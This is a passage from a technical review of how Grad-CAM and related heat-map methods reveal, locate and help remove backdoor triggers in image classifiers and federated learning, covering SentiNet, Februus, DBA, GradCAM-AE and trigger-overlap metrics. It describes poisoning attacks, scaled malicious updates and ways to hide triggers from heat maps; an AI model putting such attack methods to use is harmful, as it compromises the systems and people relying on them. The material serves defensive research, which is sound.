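Zhou and colleagues had already attributed GoogLeNet's poor localisation with CAM to its coarse last grid, which is 7 × 7. The network put the wrong label or a badly placed box on 60.1% of photographs. A version they rebuilt with a 14 × 14 grid was wrong on 56.4%, even though it was worse at naming the objects.

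### Guided Grad-CAM and later variants

Selvaraju and colleagues' own answer to the lack of detail was Guided Grad-CAM. It borrows from guided backpropagation, an older method that computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel and discards negative gradients on the way back through the network's ReLU functions. The result is a sharp picture of edges and textures, but it looks almost the same whichever class one asks about. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel:

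$$L^c_{\text{guided}} = \text{up}(L^c) \odot G^c,$$

where up(L<sup>c</sup>) is the enlarged Grad-CAM map, G<sup>c</sup> is the guided backpropagation picture and ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For "tiger cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the product highlights the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

For a backdoor, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heat map by a guided backpropagation map, might show the outline of a sticker inside a highlighted cell. It cannot recover a sticker that Grad-CAM missed, because the product is zero wherever the heat map is zero. The fine detail is also less reliable than the rough location, because it comes from guided backpropagation, which hardly depends on the class.

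Researchers have since proposed dozens of variants. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on methods of this kind in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, and *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still describes Grad-CAM as a standard baseline. One variant, LayerCAM, weights each position by the gradient there if it is positive and by zero otherwise. This makes the finer grids of earlier layers more usable, which matters for triggers, although Eshghi and colleagues warn that high-resolution methods can amplify noise.

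Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask that dims the rest of the image, and runs the network on the masked image. The resulting class score determines the feature map's weight. This tests the network's response to a large change in the image, so the flat gradient that blanked the heat map in the capped example would not matter. Score-CAM requires one run of the network for every feature map, often hundreds per image. Cai reports that it took more than 32 hours on 50,000 images with the ResNet-50 network, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes.

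## What does Grad-CAM show when a trigger is present?

The obvious way to use Grad-CAM on a backdoor is to take a triggered image, compute the heat map for the target label, and see whether it highlights the trigger. If it highlights a yellow square on a stop sign, the backdoor is only one possible explanation. Any road-sign network might respond to a bright square, even if its training data was never poisoned. (Yellow squares somewhat reduced the accuracy of the network trained on clean data.) The network might also treat that part of a sign as evidence for "speed limit" even without the square. Or the heat map might highlight the square whichever class the researcher explains.

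Separating these explanations takes more heat maps. The researcher can vary the image (clean or triggered), the label to explain (true or target) and the model (the backdoored one, or a clean model with the same design and unpoisoned training data). That gives eight combinations:

| Model | Image | Label explained | What a highlight at the trigger's position would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Triggered | Target | The trigger counts towards the target label, as one would expect from a backdoor |
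| Backdoored | Triggered | True | The highlight is not specific to the target label |
| Backdoored | Clean | Target | The model finds evidence for the target label there without any trigger |
| Backdoored | Clean | True | This model uses that position to recognise ordinary images |
| Clean | Triggered | Target | The trigger resembles the target class, even without poisoning |
| Clean | Triggered | True | Any such network responds to the trigger |
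| Clean | Clean | Target | Ordinary training images taught the network to look there for the target class |
| Clean | Clean | True | Ordinary recognition uses that position, even without poisoning |

The backdoor is the best explanation for a highlight that appears only when the image contains the trigger, the map is computed for the target label, and the model is backdoored. If the map for the true label shows the same highlight, the result is harder to interpret, because a sticker can raise the scores of both classes, and maps computed from raw scores would then mark it for both.

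If a paper shows only the Grad-CAM map of the triggered image for the target label, readers can't tell what caused the highlight. Adding the map for the same image without the sticker shows that the highlight appeared with the sticker. Showing that poisoning contributed to it also requires a comparison with a model trained without poisoned data.

### The full comparison on road signs and photographs

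Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, drew all eight maps for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained on German road signs with a small square as the trigger. They then drew eight more maps using a synthetic trigger, which they made by searching for a small pattern that pushes the backdoored model towards a chosen label. A defender can run this search without ever having seen the real trigger. For the target label, the search found a pattern that looked very much like the original square.

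In the clean model, the maps for the true and target labels differed, but adding either trigger, or both, hardly changed them. In the backdoored model, the map for the target label highlighted the trigger, whether original or synthetic, while the map for the true label looked different. Grad-CAM therefore highlighted the trigger only in the backdoored model and only for the target label, which rules out most of the rival explanations in the table.

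This evidence is good but limited, because Xu and colleagues show only one map per combination and judge the maps by eye. They also report that the backdoored model responded little to the clean image for either label, which is odd for a model that classified 96.9% of clean images correctly. The paper doesn't explain this, but if all the maps shared a colour scale, a very strong response to the trigger could have made the other maps look faint.

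Xu and colleagues then tested the units underlying the heatmap. Adding the trigger raised the largest activation in the last convolutional layer much more noticeably than the layer's overall activity. Pruning the units with unusually large activations cut the attack success rate from 81.6% to 48.4% and clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.2%. Those units evidently contributed to the backdoor, but the attack still succeeded about half the time without them.

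Abad and colleagues repeated the eight-way comparison on four networks, using CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 128 × 128 pixels and a black square in the top left corner as the trigger. The trigger made little difference to the clean models' maps. In the backdoored versions of GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG, the highlight stayed where it was for clean images and moved to the corner for triggered ones. Their description of the triggered images does not distinguish between the true and target labels, so it shows less about how the choice of label affects the map than Xu and colleagues' maps do.

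The fourth network, AlexNet, gave a spread-out map that did not particularly highlight the trigger. This is a useful check, because the attack had largely failed on this network and Grad-CAM did not show a backdoor that the model had barely learned. The architecture is probably not the reason, since Xu and colleagues got a clear highlight from an AlexNet in which the attack worked.

In the three networks where the highlight moved, Abad and colleagues had frozen the convolutional filters, which were pretrained on ordinary photographs. Only the final fully connected layer and the layers that rescale activations could change. The models must therefore have recognised the black square mostly by reusing existing features rather than by learning a new filter for it. Grad-CAM would highlight the corner in either case, so the maps alone don't show how the network recognises the square.

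The maps are also coarse: ResNet's last layer has a grid of only 4 × 4 cells for images of this size, and the trigger fills about a tenth of one cell. (How closely heat maps match known triggers is a question for measurement, and a later section takes it up.)

### A finer view from a middle layer

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in a network that checks chest X-rays for 14 diseases. Their triggers were black squares one to four pixels wide, and even a single pixel could make the attack succeed almost every time.

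In one chest X-ray study, Grad-CAM maps were drawn from the network's last convolutional layer and from a middle layer, the 207th. For a clean X-ray, the last layer's map highlighted the middle of the lungs. When the trigger was present, the highlight shifted towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. The middle layer's map located the trigger more precisely, but it also had some stray highlights on the clean image.

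Nwadike and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the trigger, since earlier layers pick up a simple feature like a few black pixels more directly. Finer grids in earlier layers don't explain it, because the middle layer they chose had feature maps with the same dimensions as those of the last layer. The simplicity explanation would also explain why Selvaraju and colleagues got worse maps of whole cats and dogs from earlier layers. The best layer for finding a trigger may therefore depend on the trigger, so someone who doesn't know what the trigger looks like may not know which layer to use.

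Of the eight combinations, the X-ray study covers at most two or three. It shows maps for one image, with and without the trigger, from the backdoored model at three stages of training, and doesn't specify which label the maps explain. Without maps from a clean model, we can't tell whether a chest X-ray network with no backdoor would also have responded to a black square on the breastbone. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that radiologists could use such maps to question a doubtful diagnosis. They acknowledge that they did not test triggers placed where a doctor would expect to see disease, and a highlight there would look reasonable.

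### SentiNet: pasting the region onto other images

A person has to look at all these maps and decide whether the highlight is suspicious. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, replaced that judgement with an experiment. If the highlighted region contains a trigger, it should produce the same label when someone pastes it onto a different picture. SentiNet works as follows:

1. It splits the image into segments, classifies each one, and keeps the two most confident labels other than the one the model gave the whole image.
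2. It draws the Grad-CAM map for the model's label and keeps the region above 15% of the map's maximum. It also makes smaller versions of this region by subtracting whatever the maps for the other two labels highlight.
3. It pastes each region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them now get the suspicious label.
4. It pastes the same shapes filled with random noise and records how confident the model is on average.
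5. It flags the image if these two numbers fall well outside the range found for clean images.

Subtracting the heat maps for other labels from the target label's map helps separate the trigger from the rest of the image. In a face recogniser, for example, the target label's map covered both the trigger and the face, and the subtraction left mostly the trigger.

The noise is a control, because a large region can change the label just by covering the object. In that case, noise of the same shape would also disrupt the model's prediction. A trigger changes the label on many images, but the model stays fairly confident when noise takes the trigger's place.

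Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored networks and a clean one. For the clean network they used an adversarial patch, a sticker designed to fool a network that the attacker hasn't tampered with. The table includes only attacks that fooled the model.

| Network | Attack | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | Trigger planted by altering weights | 365 of 368 (99.2%) | 1 of 400 (0.3%) |
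| Road-sign network | Yellow flower, planted by poisoning | 114 of 134 (85.1%) | 19 of 145 (13.1%) |
| Clean photograph classifier | Adversarial patch | 333 of 338 (98.5%) | 4.8% |

SentiNet's result was by far the weakest on the road-sign network, which came from Gu and colleagues. If one stop sign in a thousand carried the flower, SentiNet would raise about 150 false alarms for every real one. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the network's coarser heat maps, which probably led SentiNet to cut out parts of the sign along with the flower.

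The last row shows that a positive result does not prove there is a backdoor. SentiNet detects image regions that produce the same label when copied onto other images, and a clean network can also respond to some regions this way. SentiNet also works poorly on very large stickers, especially if the attacker makes them partly transparent.

### Februus: removing the region and repainting it

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) is meant for cases such as self-driving cars, where rejecting a suspicious image doesn't help because the car still has to read the road sign. It therefore tries to repair every image, without first deciding whether a trigger is present.

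Februus draws the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label, covers the brightest region with a grey box, and uses a generative network to fill in that region with plausible content. The original model then classifies the repaired image. Without the filling-in step, accuracy could fall by as much as 10%. The network is trained on unlabelled images with random holes in them, so the defender needs no triggered examples. For each task, Doan and colleagues set the threshold for removal so that it removed as much of the image as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on test images below 2%.

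The experiments used small photographs, two collections of road sign images, and faces. The triggers included a flower, a Post-it note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo.

| Images | Attack success before → after (%) | Accuracy on repaired triggered images (%) | Clean accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 → 0.25 | 90.08 | 90.79 → 90.18 |
| German road signs | 100 → 0.00 | 96.64 | 96.78 → 95.13 |
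| Belgian road signs | 100 → 0.12 | 96.98 | 97.04 → 95.60 |
| Faces | 100 → 0.00 | 91.78 | 91.86 → 91.79 |

Februus has no false alarms in the usual sense, so its harm is measured as lost accuracy on clean images, which was at most 1.65 points. On both sets of road signs, the model was more accurate on repaired triggered images than on repaired clean ones. This is probably because Februus removes the brightest region of the Grad-CAM map, which is the trigger in a triggered image but part of the sign in a clean one.

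These results are also evidence that Grad-CAM usually highlights the trigger. If the heat map had missed it, Februus would have repainted some other part of the picture and the attack would still have worked. A success rate near zero means that the highlighted region nearly always contained enough of the trigger that repainting the region stopped the attack. SentiNet tests whether the region is enough to produce the target label in pictures of other things. A heat map alone can't establish either result, because making one doesn't change the image.

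However, the two tests evaluate the region, which need not match the trigger. Februus would succeed just as well if it removed the flower and much of the sign around it. It would also succeed if it removed only half of a trigger that needs both halves to work.

Februus was less effective against a backdoor that worked only on certain people's faces. Doan and colleagues poisoned images of 50 of the 170 people in the face collection, so that the trigger would change the label only for them. Februus reduced the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%, and accuracy on the repaired images was 83.61%. Removing more of each image could have lowered the success rate further, but it would also have reduced accuracy. With a very large trigger, a Post-it covering a quarter of the image, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time after repair, but accuracy fell to 80.61% because Februus had to fill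 in so much of the image.

An attacker who knows about these defences can try to keep the trigger out of the heat map. Doan and colleagues tested this by training with a penalty on any Grad-CAM response to triggered images. A weak penalty had little effect on the heat maps, and a strong one damaged both the attack and the model's accuracy on clean images. They found this reassuring, but they tried only a few ways of hiding a trigger.

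### How heat-map defences fare now

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, still includes SentiNet, but SentiNet has not always worked as well on newer models. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. SentiNet wrongly rejected around 10% of the clean images and let through 35.2% of the triggered ones, compared with about 15% on the road signs. It is also slow. Doan and colleagues measured 23.3 seconds per image on a face recognition task, compared with 0.03 seconds for Februus, although Chou and colleagues put SentiNet's delay at about 2.5 seconds.

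Later systems have kept Februus's plan but replaced parts of it. *DataElixir* (2023) describes one that still finds the trigger with Grad-CAM but repaints with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. It also describes ZIP, which uses no heat map and instead degrades the whole image to destroy any trigger, then restores the lost detail. Not having to find the trigger is an advantage when the trigger covers the whole image. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that Februus removes many patch-like triggers, but that the field is moving away from defences that rely only on locating a suspicious region of the image.

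Researchers still use attribution maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM, to check which parts of an image a model relies on. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US government research programme on backdoors, describes a defence that rejects images whose maps look abnormal. On a set of backdoored image classifiers, this defence stopped more attacks than simple pruning did and preserved more accuracy on clean images. According to the report, such methods may not work for models that locate or outline objects in a scene, because triggers there usually leave no clear anomaly in the map.

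*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces CLIPGuard, the 2026 method most similar to Februus. It is built for users who can run CLIP but cannot see inside it. Grad-CAM needs gradients, which these users cannot access, so CLIPGuard masks one square of the image at a time and measures how much the model's output changes. It looks for objects in the most sensitive squares, tests the effect of removing each one, and repaints those that seem to be triggers. Its heat map comes from masking much like the patch-covering test that Selvaraju and colleagues used to check Grad-CAM.

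Across four older kinds of attack on everyday photographs, CLIPGuard reduced the average success rate from 98.4% to 3.2%. Average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.0%, a much larger loss than Februus caused on any of its four tasks, though the models and images differed. In a test with misleading words written into the pictures, the attack succeeded 8.8% of the time with a 4 × 4 grid and 5.0% with an 8 × 8 grid. Finer grids brought no further improvement.

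## What has Grad-CAM shown about backdoors in federated learning?

SentiNet, Februus and CLIPGuard all examine images that someone submits to a finished model, regardless of who trained it. In federated learning, many parties train the model together, for example hospitals that are not allowed to share their patients' scans, and any of them could be an attacker.

A central server runs the training in rounds. In round t it sends the current global model G<sup>t</sup> to n of the parties. Each party i trains its copy on its own data, which gives a local model L<sub>i</sub><sup>t+1</sup>, and sends back only the update, the difference between the two sets of weights. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model:

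$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right),$$

where η is the server's learning rate. If η is 1, the new global model is the plain average of the n local models. The original version of this rule, called federated averaging, gives more weight to parties with more data. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, prefer equal weights, because an attacker could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

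Averaging dilutes a backdoor planted by only one party. With ten parties and η = 0.1, the server multiplies each update by 0.01. An attacker can cancel this by multiplying its own update by 100, which moves the global model to the attacker's version in one round. The attacker can also send poisoned updates of ordinary size over many rounds.

### A trigger in four pieces

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divided the trigger among several attackers. In its experiments on handwritten digits, the whole pattern, or global trigger, was four short white bars in the top left corner. Each of four attackers pasted one bar, its local trigger, onto 20 of every 64 training images and labelled those images "2". No training image contained all four bars, yet the averaged model labelled images with the whole pattern "2" more often than images with any single bar.

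Xie and colleagues compared the distributed attack with an ordinary one, in which a single party uses the whole trigger. In one test the attackers sent scaled-up updates and then stopped, and honest updates gradually weakened the backdoor. After 50 rounds the distributed attack still succeeded on 89% of triggered digits, against 21% for the ordinary attack. Some of that lead may come from sending four scaled updates instead of one. When the single attacker also sent four, each with a quarter of the usual share of poisoned images, the distributed attack kept its lead on digits but did worse on two collections of photographs.

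### Heat maps of three digits

To explain the attack, Xie and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for six versions of a handwritten 4: clean, with each of four bars alone, and with all four bars together, which form the global trigger. They drew maps for both the true label, 4, and the target label, 2. With any single bar, the model still classified the digit as a 4, and the maps showed no highlight in the top left corner, where the bar was. Most of these maps resembled those for the clean image. With all four bars, the model classified the digit as a 2 and the highlight moved to the top left corner. In similar sets of maps for an 8 and a 5, the label also changed to 2 only when all four bars were present.

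All these maps come from the backdoored model, with none from a clean model for comparison. The single-bar images make up for this a little, since they show that a few white pixels in the corner don't attract the highlight by themselves. But the global trigger has four times as many white pixels, and a clean model might respond to that many.

It is hard to see why Xie and colleagues take the similarity between the single-bar maps and the clean maps as a sign that the attack is stealthy.

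Single-bar images exist only on the attackers' machines, where nobody else looks at them. Once the model is in use, the attacker has to submit an image with the global trigger, and the heat map for that image clearly marks the trigger.

During training the server receives updates but no images, so stealth depends on whether the attackers' updates look like honest ones. Maps from the averaged model don't show whether they do. A map from one attacker's local model would be more relevant, and it might well highlight that attacker's bar, because the attacker trained the model on it.

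The paper has better evidence on updates, from two aggregation rules designed to resist attackers. One, RFA, replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, a central point that a few outliers can't shift far. On digits, the four attackers' updates were on average 1.03 to 1.48 from this point, and the single attacker's were 2.57 away. On loan records the gap was much smaller, 0.71 to 0.75 against 0.81. Xie and colleagues give no distances for honest parties, so it's unclear how much either attack stood out from them.

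The other rule, FoolsGold, reduces the weight of parties that keep sending similar updates. On digits it gave each of the four distributed attackers almost the full weight of 1, the same as the single attacker, so together they had four times the influence. By round 30 the distributed attack succeeded 91.55% of the time and the ordinary one 2.91%. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, FoolsGold gave each distributed attacker less weight than the single one (0.26 to 0.88, against 0.99), but their weights added up to 2.35. Xie and colleagues attribute the attack's success to this larger total, which is a different advantage from stealth.

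### How the pieces combine

The maps show that the whole pattern matters, but not how averaging joined the pieces. The global model may have a weak, separate response to each bar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attacker's local model adds 8 points to the score for "2" when it sees its bar, and that averaging over ten parties cuts this to 0.8. If the score for "4" leads by 2 points, one bar is too weak to change the prediction, but four bars add 3.2 points, which is enough. This is only a rough picture, because averaging weights is not quite the same as averaging scores. Alternatively, some unit may respond only to the four bars together. Grad-CAM adds the feature maps into one picture, so the highlight could look the same either way. Testing images with two or three bars, or silencing units, would help distinguish the two explanations.

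Xie and colleagues also found that the attack worked poorly when they put the four local triggers in the four corners of the image. If each bar only added to the target class's score, the distance between the bars should matter less. The result favours the explanation that some units respond only when the bars are close together. Xie and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, based on the small regions that convolutional filters cover, but they did not test it directly.

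The distributed attack also seems to depend on when the attackers take part. The maps of the 8 and the 5, and presumably those of the 4, come from a model that all four attackers had poisoned in every round since round 10. Dao and colleagues instead chose the participants at random, so the attackers rarely took part together. The distributed attack then succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 photographs, against 58.2% for an ordinary fixed trigger of the same size. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%. When Dao and colleagues restored conditions like the original ones, the distributed attack again became stronger and lasted longer. The Grad-CAM figure therefore describes a model trained in conditions that suited the attack, and at a success rate of 0.2% there would be almost no backdoor for a heat map to show.

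### Decision trees for digits and loans

Xie and colleagues also trained soft decision trees to imitate their networks. At each branching point, the tree multiplies every input feature by a learned weight and uses the sum to set the probability of going left or right. Each leaf holds a probability for every class. The weights are easier to interpret than a network's, and they describe the tree's behaviour on all inputs, whereas a Grad-CAM map describes one image. But because the tree only imitates the network, a feature that matters to the tree may not matter equally to the network. The trees reached about 90% accuracy on both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

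For digits, the tree that imitated the backdoored model put much more extreme weights on the trigger's pixels than the clean model's tree did. Digits with the trigger took the wrong branch at the tree's first split.

The loan experiment predicts the status of a loan from 91 features. Three attackers each altered two features that mattered little to the clean model, such as the number of tax liens. Xie and colleagues ranked the features by the size of their weights at the first branching point and converted the ranks to a scale on which higher means more important:

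| Features | Clean model's tree | Backdoored model's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Six that the attackers altered | 1 to 8 | 28 to 82 |
| Six that were already important | 89 to 98 | 80 to 98 |

They describe the altered features as having become highly important, which fits the 82 better than the 28.

A second measure multiplies each weight by the feature's value. In the backdoored model's tree, the six altered features scored between 8 and 34 on clean records and between 91 and 98 on triggered ones. The scores would rise even if the backdoor had not changed the weights, because the trigger sets these features to values of up to 100, while the average of every feature is below 10. Testing a clean tree on triggered records would show how much of the increase comes from the values. However, the plotted scores for the clean tree are identical in the clean and triggered comparisons, which suggests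 that Xie and colleagues used clean records for it both times.

### Who could draw these maps

Reproducing the digit figure requires the model, an image and the trigger. The attackers have all three, because the server sends them the global model. The server has the global model and can work out each local model from its update, but it has neither the parties' images nor the trigger. It could use images of its own if it had any, but Dao and colleagues assume it has none, because requiring clean data contradicts the privacy federated learning is supposed to provide. Their software includes Grad-CAM for researchers to use after training.

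Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, used a related method to check a defence. Their server counts how many updates would raise each weight and how many would lower it. If the difference between the two counts is below a threshold, the server moves that weight in the opposite direction to the average update. In a test on pictures of clothing, the undefended model labelled every triggered sandal "sneaker", and the defended model labelled none that way. The defence lowered overall accuracy from 93.4% to 92.9%.

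They then applied Gradient SHAP, which uses gradients to score individual pixels, to one image of a sandal and one of a handwritten 1, both containing the trigger, a small plus sign. In a model trained without any attack, the important pixels lay on or around the object. In the attacked model without the defence, they shifted towards the trigger, and for the sandal they lay almost entirely on it. With the defence, they moved partly back towards the object. This comparison includes a clean model, which the Grad-CAM figure lacks. However, Ozdayi and colleagues deliberately picked images that the defended model classified correctly and the undefended model got wrong. The maps therefore show two cases where the defence worked, and the success rates are much better evidence that it works in general.

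### Comparing heat maps across parties

A server with even one suitable image can draw a heat map for every local model and look for the odd ones out. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GradCAM-AE*, built a defence on this idea:

1. The server picks one clean test image and draws a Grad-CAM map of it for each local model.
2. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on all the maps.
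3. It flags maps whose reconstruction error exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations.
4. Every three rounds, it excludes parties that it has flagged at least twice.

*Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) replaced Grad-CAM with LayerCAM, which keeps a separate weight for each position. The table gives results for parties that held different mixes of classes, a setting that makes honest models harder to tell from malicious ones.

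| Maps | Network | Images | Attackers caught (%) | Flags that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 94.3 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-18 | German road signs | 100 | 99.0 |
| Grad-CAM | RegNetY-800MF | CIFAR-100 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| LayerCAM | RegNetY-800MF | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet-50 | Tiny ImageNet | 92.8 | 93.1 |

Multi-Krum, an older defence that rejects updates far from their neighbours, caught 8.5% of the attackers in the first of these settings. Two of the 20 parties were malicious, so picking two at random would have caught 10% on average.

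The weaker Grad-CAM result on CIFAR-100 is at least partly due to one round with very uneven data, in which Grad-CAM produced no heat map for four honest parties and the server flagged them as attackers. For Tiny ImageNet, the paper reports that the server wrongly flagged 23.8% of honest parties. That contradicts the paper's overall accuracy of 98.8%, because it would mean about five mistakes among 24 parties.

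The threshold also limits how many attackers the method can catch. If three of 24 parties have equally large errors and the rest have equally small ones, the large errors are only about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. This may be why LayerCAM missed some attackers at a threshold of 2.5 but caught all of them at 1, 1.5 and 2. With more attackers, the large errors would be fewer standard deviations above the average.

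None of these numbers concerns backdoors, because the attackers in both papers were trying to lower the global model's accuracy while keeping their updates close to everyone else's. The developers of the Grad-CAM version expect it to work on backdoors too. They think a backdoored local model would produce an unusual map, but they leave the test to future work. It may not work, because the server draws its maps from a clean image, and a backdoored model is supposed to treat clean images normally. In the experiments of Abad and colleagues, the highlight moved to the trigger's corner only when the trigger was present. But a local model just trained on poisoned data might differ more from honest ones than a finished model does, so the method could still work.

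Flipped labels are easier to detect than backdoors. When a party mislabels whole classes, the model treats ordinary images differently, so those images can expose the attack without a trigger. *Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Using Explainable AI* describes a method that finds such parties by clustering Grad-CAM maps from different participants.

Several defences that do target backdoors compare something other than heat maps. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, give the server 64 images and look for local models whose internal activations vary unusually little, along with other warning signs. They call this measure of variance "attention", but it produces no heat map. They report an average attack success rate of about 1.67% when parties' data differed. *FedNIA* (2025) needs no images; it feeds random noise to each local model and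 checks the resulting activations with an autoencoder. *DeTrigger* (2024) analyses the gradients of local models to search for the trigger itself. *FedSurrogate* (2026) works directly on the updates. It finds the layers in which parties' updates differ most in direction, and replaces those layers in suspected attackers' models with the corresponding layers from a similar model that it trusts.

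## How accurately do heat maps mark a known trigger?

Researchers judged most of the heat maps described so far by eye, or by whether a defence built on them worked. The experimenter knows which pixels a planted trigger covers, so a program can also score any heat map against those pixels.

A common way to score heat maps of ordinary photographs is to black out the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much worse the model does. But a partly blacked-out image is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Retraining the model on blacked-out images avoids this, but it takes a lot of computing and the explanation then concerns a different model. In 2020, Lin and colleagues proposed using triggers to avoid both problems.

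### Overlap and recovery

Their main measure of location is intersection over union, or overlap for short. If B is the region the trigger covers and B′ is the region the heat map highlights, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap B')}{\text{area}(B \cup B')}.$$

A perfect match scores 1, and two regions with no pixels in common score 0. Suppose the trigger is a square 40 pixels wide and the heat map highlights a square of the same size, but 20 pixels too far to the left. The squares share 800 pixels and together cover 2,400, so the overlap is only 0.33, even though the map covers half the trigger.

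The recovering rate measures whether the highlighted region matters to the model. It is the share of triggered images that get their true label back once the highlighted pixels are restored from the clean image:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[F(\hat{x}_i) = y_i\right],$$

where x̂<sub>i</sub> is the partly restored image, y<sub>i</sub> its true label, and the bracket counts 1 if the two sides agree and 0 otherwise.

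Overlap and recovering rate can differ widely. If a box 50 pixels wide surrounds a trigger 20 pixels wide, the overlap is 0.16, yet restoring the box removes the whole trigger. A useless method that always highlighted the entire image would undo every attack, with an overlap below 0.01. A high recovering rate is therefore weak evidence that a method locates triggers accurately, unless the highlighted region is reasonably small.

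### Seven methods on 36 models

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet models, which sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Eighteen of the models had one target label and a grey-scale square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and sat either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other 18 models had eight target labels each, with a different trigger for each label, and the triggers varied in colour, shape or texture. Lin and colleagues tested the models on 100 images and counted only the triggered versions that fooled the model.

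Averaging the published scores over each group of 18 models gives:

| Method | How it finds important pixels | Overlap, one target | Recovery, one target | Overlap, eight targets | Recovery, eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Takes the gradient of the output for each pixel | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | Does the same, but drops negative gradients on the way back | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
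| Grad-CAM | Adds up weighted feature maps | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the previous two maps | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Occlusion | Slides a patch over the image and records how the output changes | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Feature ablation | Alters fixed groups of pixels, one group at a time | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| LIME | Hides random sets of regions and fits a simple linear model to the outputs | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

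Grad-CAM had the lowest average overlap in both groups, but its results varied widely. On the single-target models, its overlap ranged from 0.02 for a small trigger at random positions in AlexNet to 0.74 for a large corner trigger in ResNet-50.

Much of this variation depends on the network. With a 40-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 had an overlap of 0.17, and restoring the highlighted region brought back the true label in 13% of images. With the same trigger on ResNet-50, the overlap was 0.59 and the true label always came back. Across all the single-target models, Grad-CAM's recovering rate averaged 88% on ResNet-50, 52% on AlexNet and 39% on VGG-16. According to Lin and colleagues, the highlighted region covered the entire trigger on ResNet-50, but only a small part of the trigger's interior on the other two.

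This may be due to how the networks end. ResNet-50 ends the way CAM requires, while VGG-16 and AlexNet end in several fully connected layers. That is a guess, which the study didn't test. Coarse maps can't explain the result, because VGG-16 has a finer last grid than ResNet-50.

LIME recovered triggers best. On the eight-target models, it had the highest recovering rate in 14 of 18 cases, including five ties with occlusion. *What Do You See?* concludes that LIME is the only one of the seven methods that can uncover the whole trigger. This conclusion seems too strong given the overlap scores. For triggers that differed in shape, LIME's overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18, while its recovering rate was between 75% and 100%. The regions it highlighted were probably much larger than the triggers.

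For randomly placed shapes, every recovering rate is a multiple of one quarter on VGG-16 and of one seventh on ResNet-50. This pattern suggests that the two rows rest on only four and seven images, so they are weak evidence.

### Leftover pixels and stretched boxes

A heat map can cover nearly all of a trigger and still fail the recovery test. In an AlexNet example from Lin and colleagues, the highlighted region covered almost all of a small trigger. The model still gave the wrong label after they restored that region, because the part of the trigger that remained was enough to cause the error.

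The training data make this unsurprising. Every poisoned image contains the full trigger and carries the target label, and every clean image contains no trigger at all. No image shows the model a fragment of the trigger with a correct label, so nothing in training teaches it to ignore fragments. *What Do You See?* warns that this is a problem for defences that cut out or repaint the highlighted region, such as SentiNet and Februus. (Februus mostly escaped it, probably because it removed as much of each image as it could afford to.)

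The scores also depend on how a program turns a heat map, which has a value at every pixel, into a region. Lin and colleagues ran an edge detector on each map and drew the smallest rectangle that enclosed all the edges. A stray speck can therefore sharply lower an accurate map's score. If a map marks a trigger 20 pixels wide perfectly but also has a speck 80 pixels to its left, the rectangle becomes 100 pixels wide and the overlap drops from 1 to 0.2. The rectangle can also make a score too high, because a map that marked only the outline of a square would score as if it had marked the whole square. If an image contained two triggers, the rectangle would include everything between them, a limitation that Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

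### The same test with different scoring

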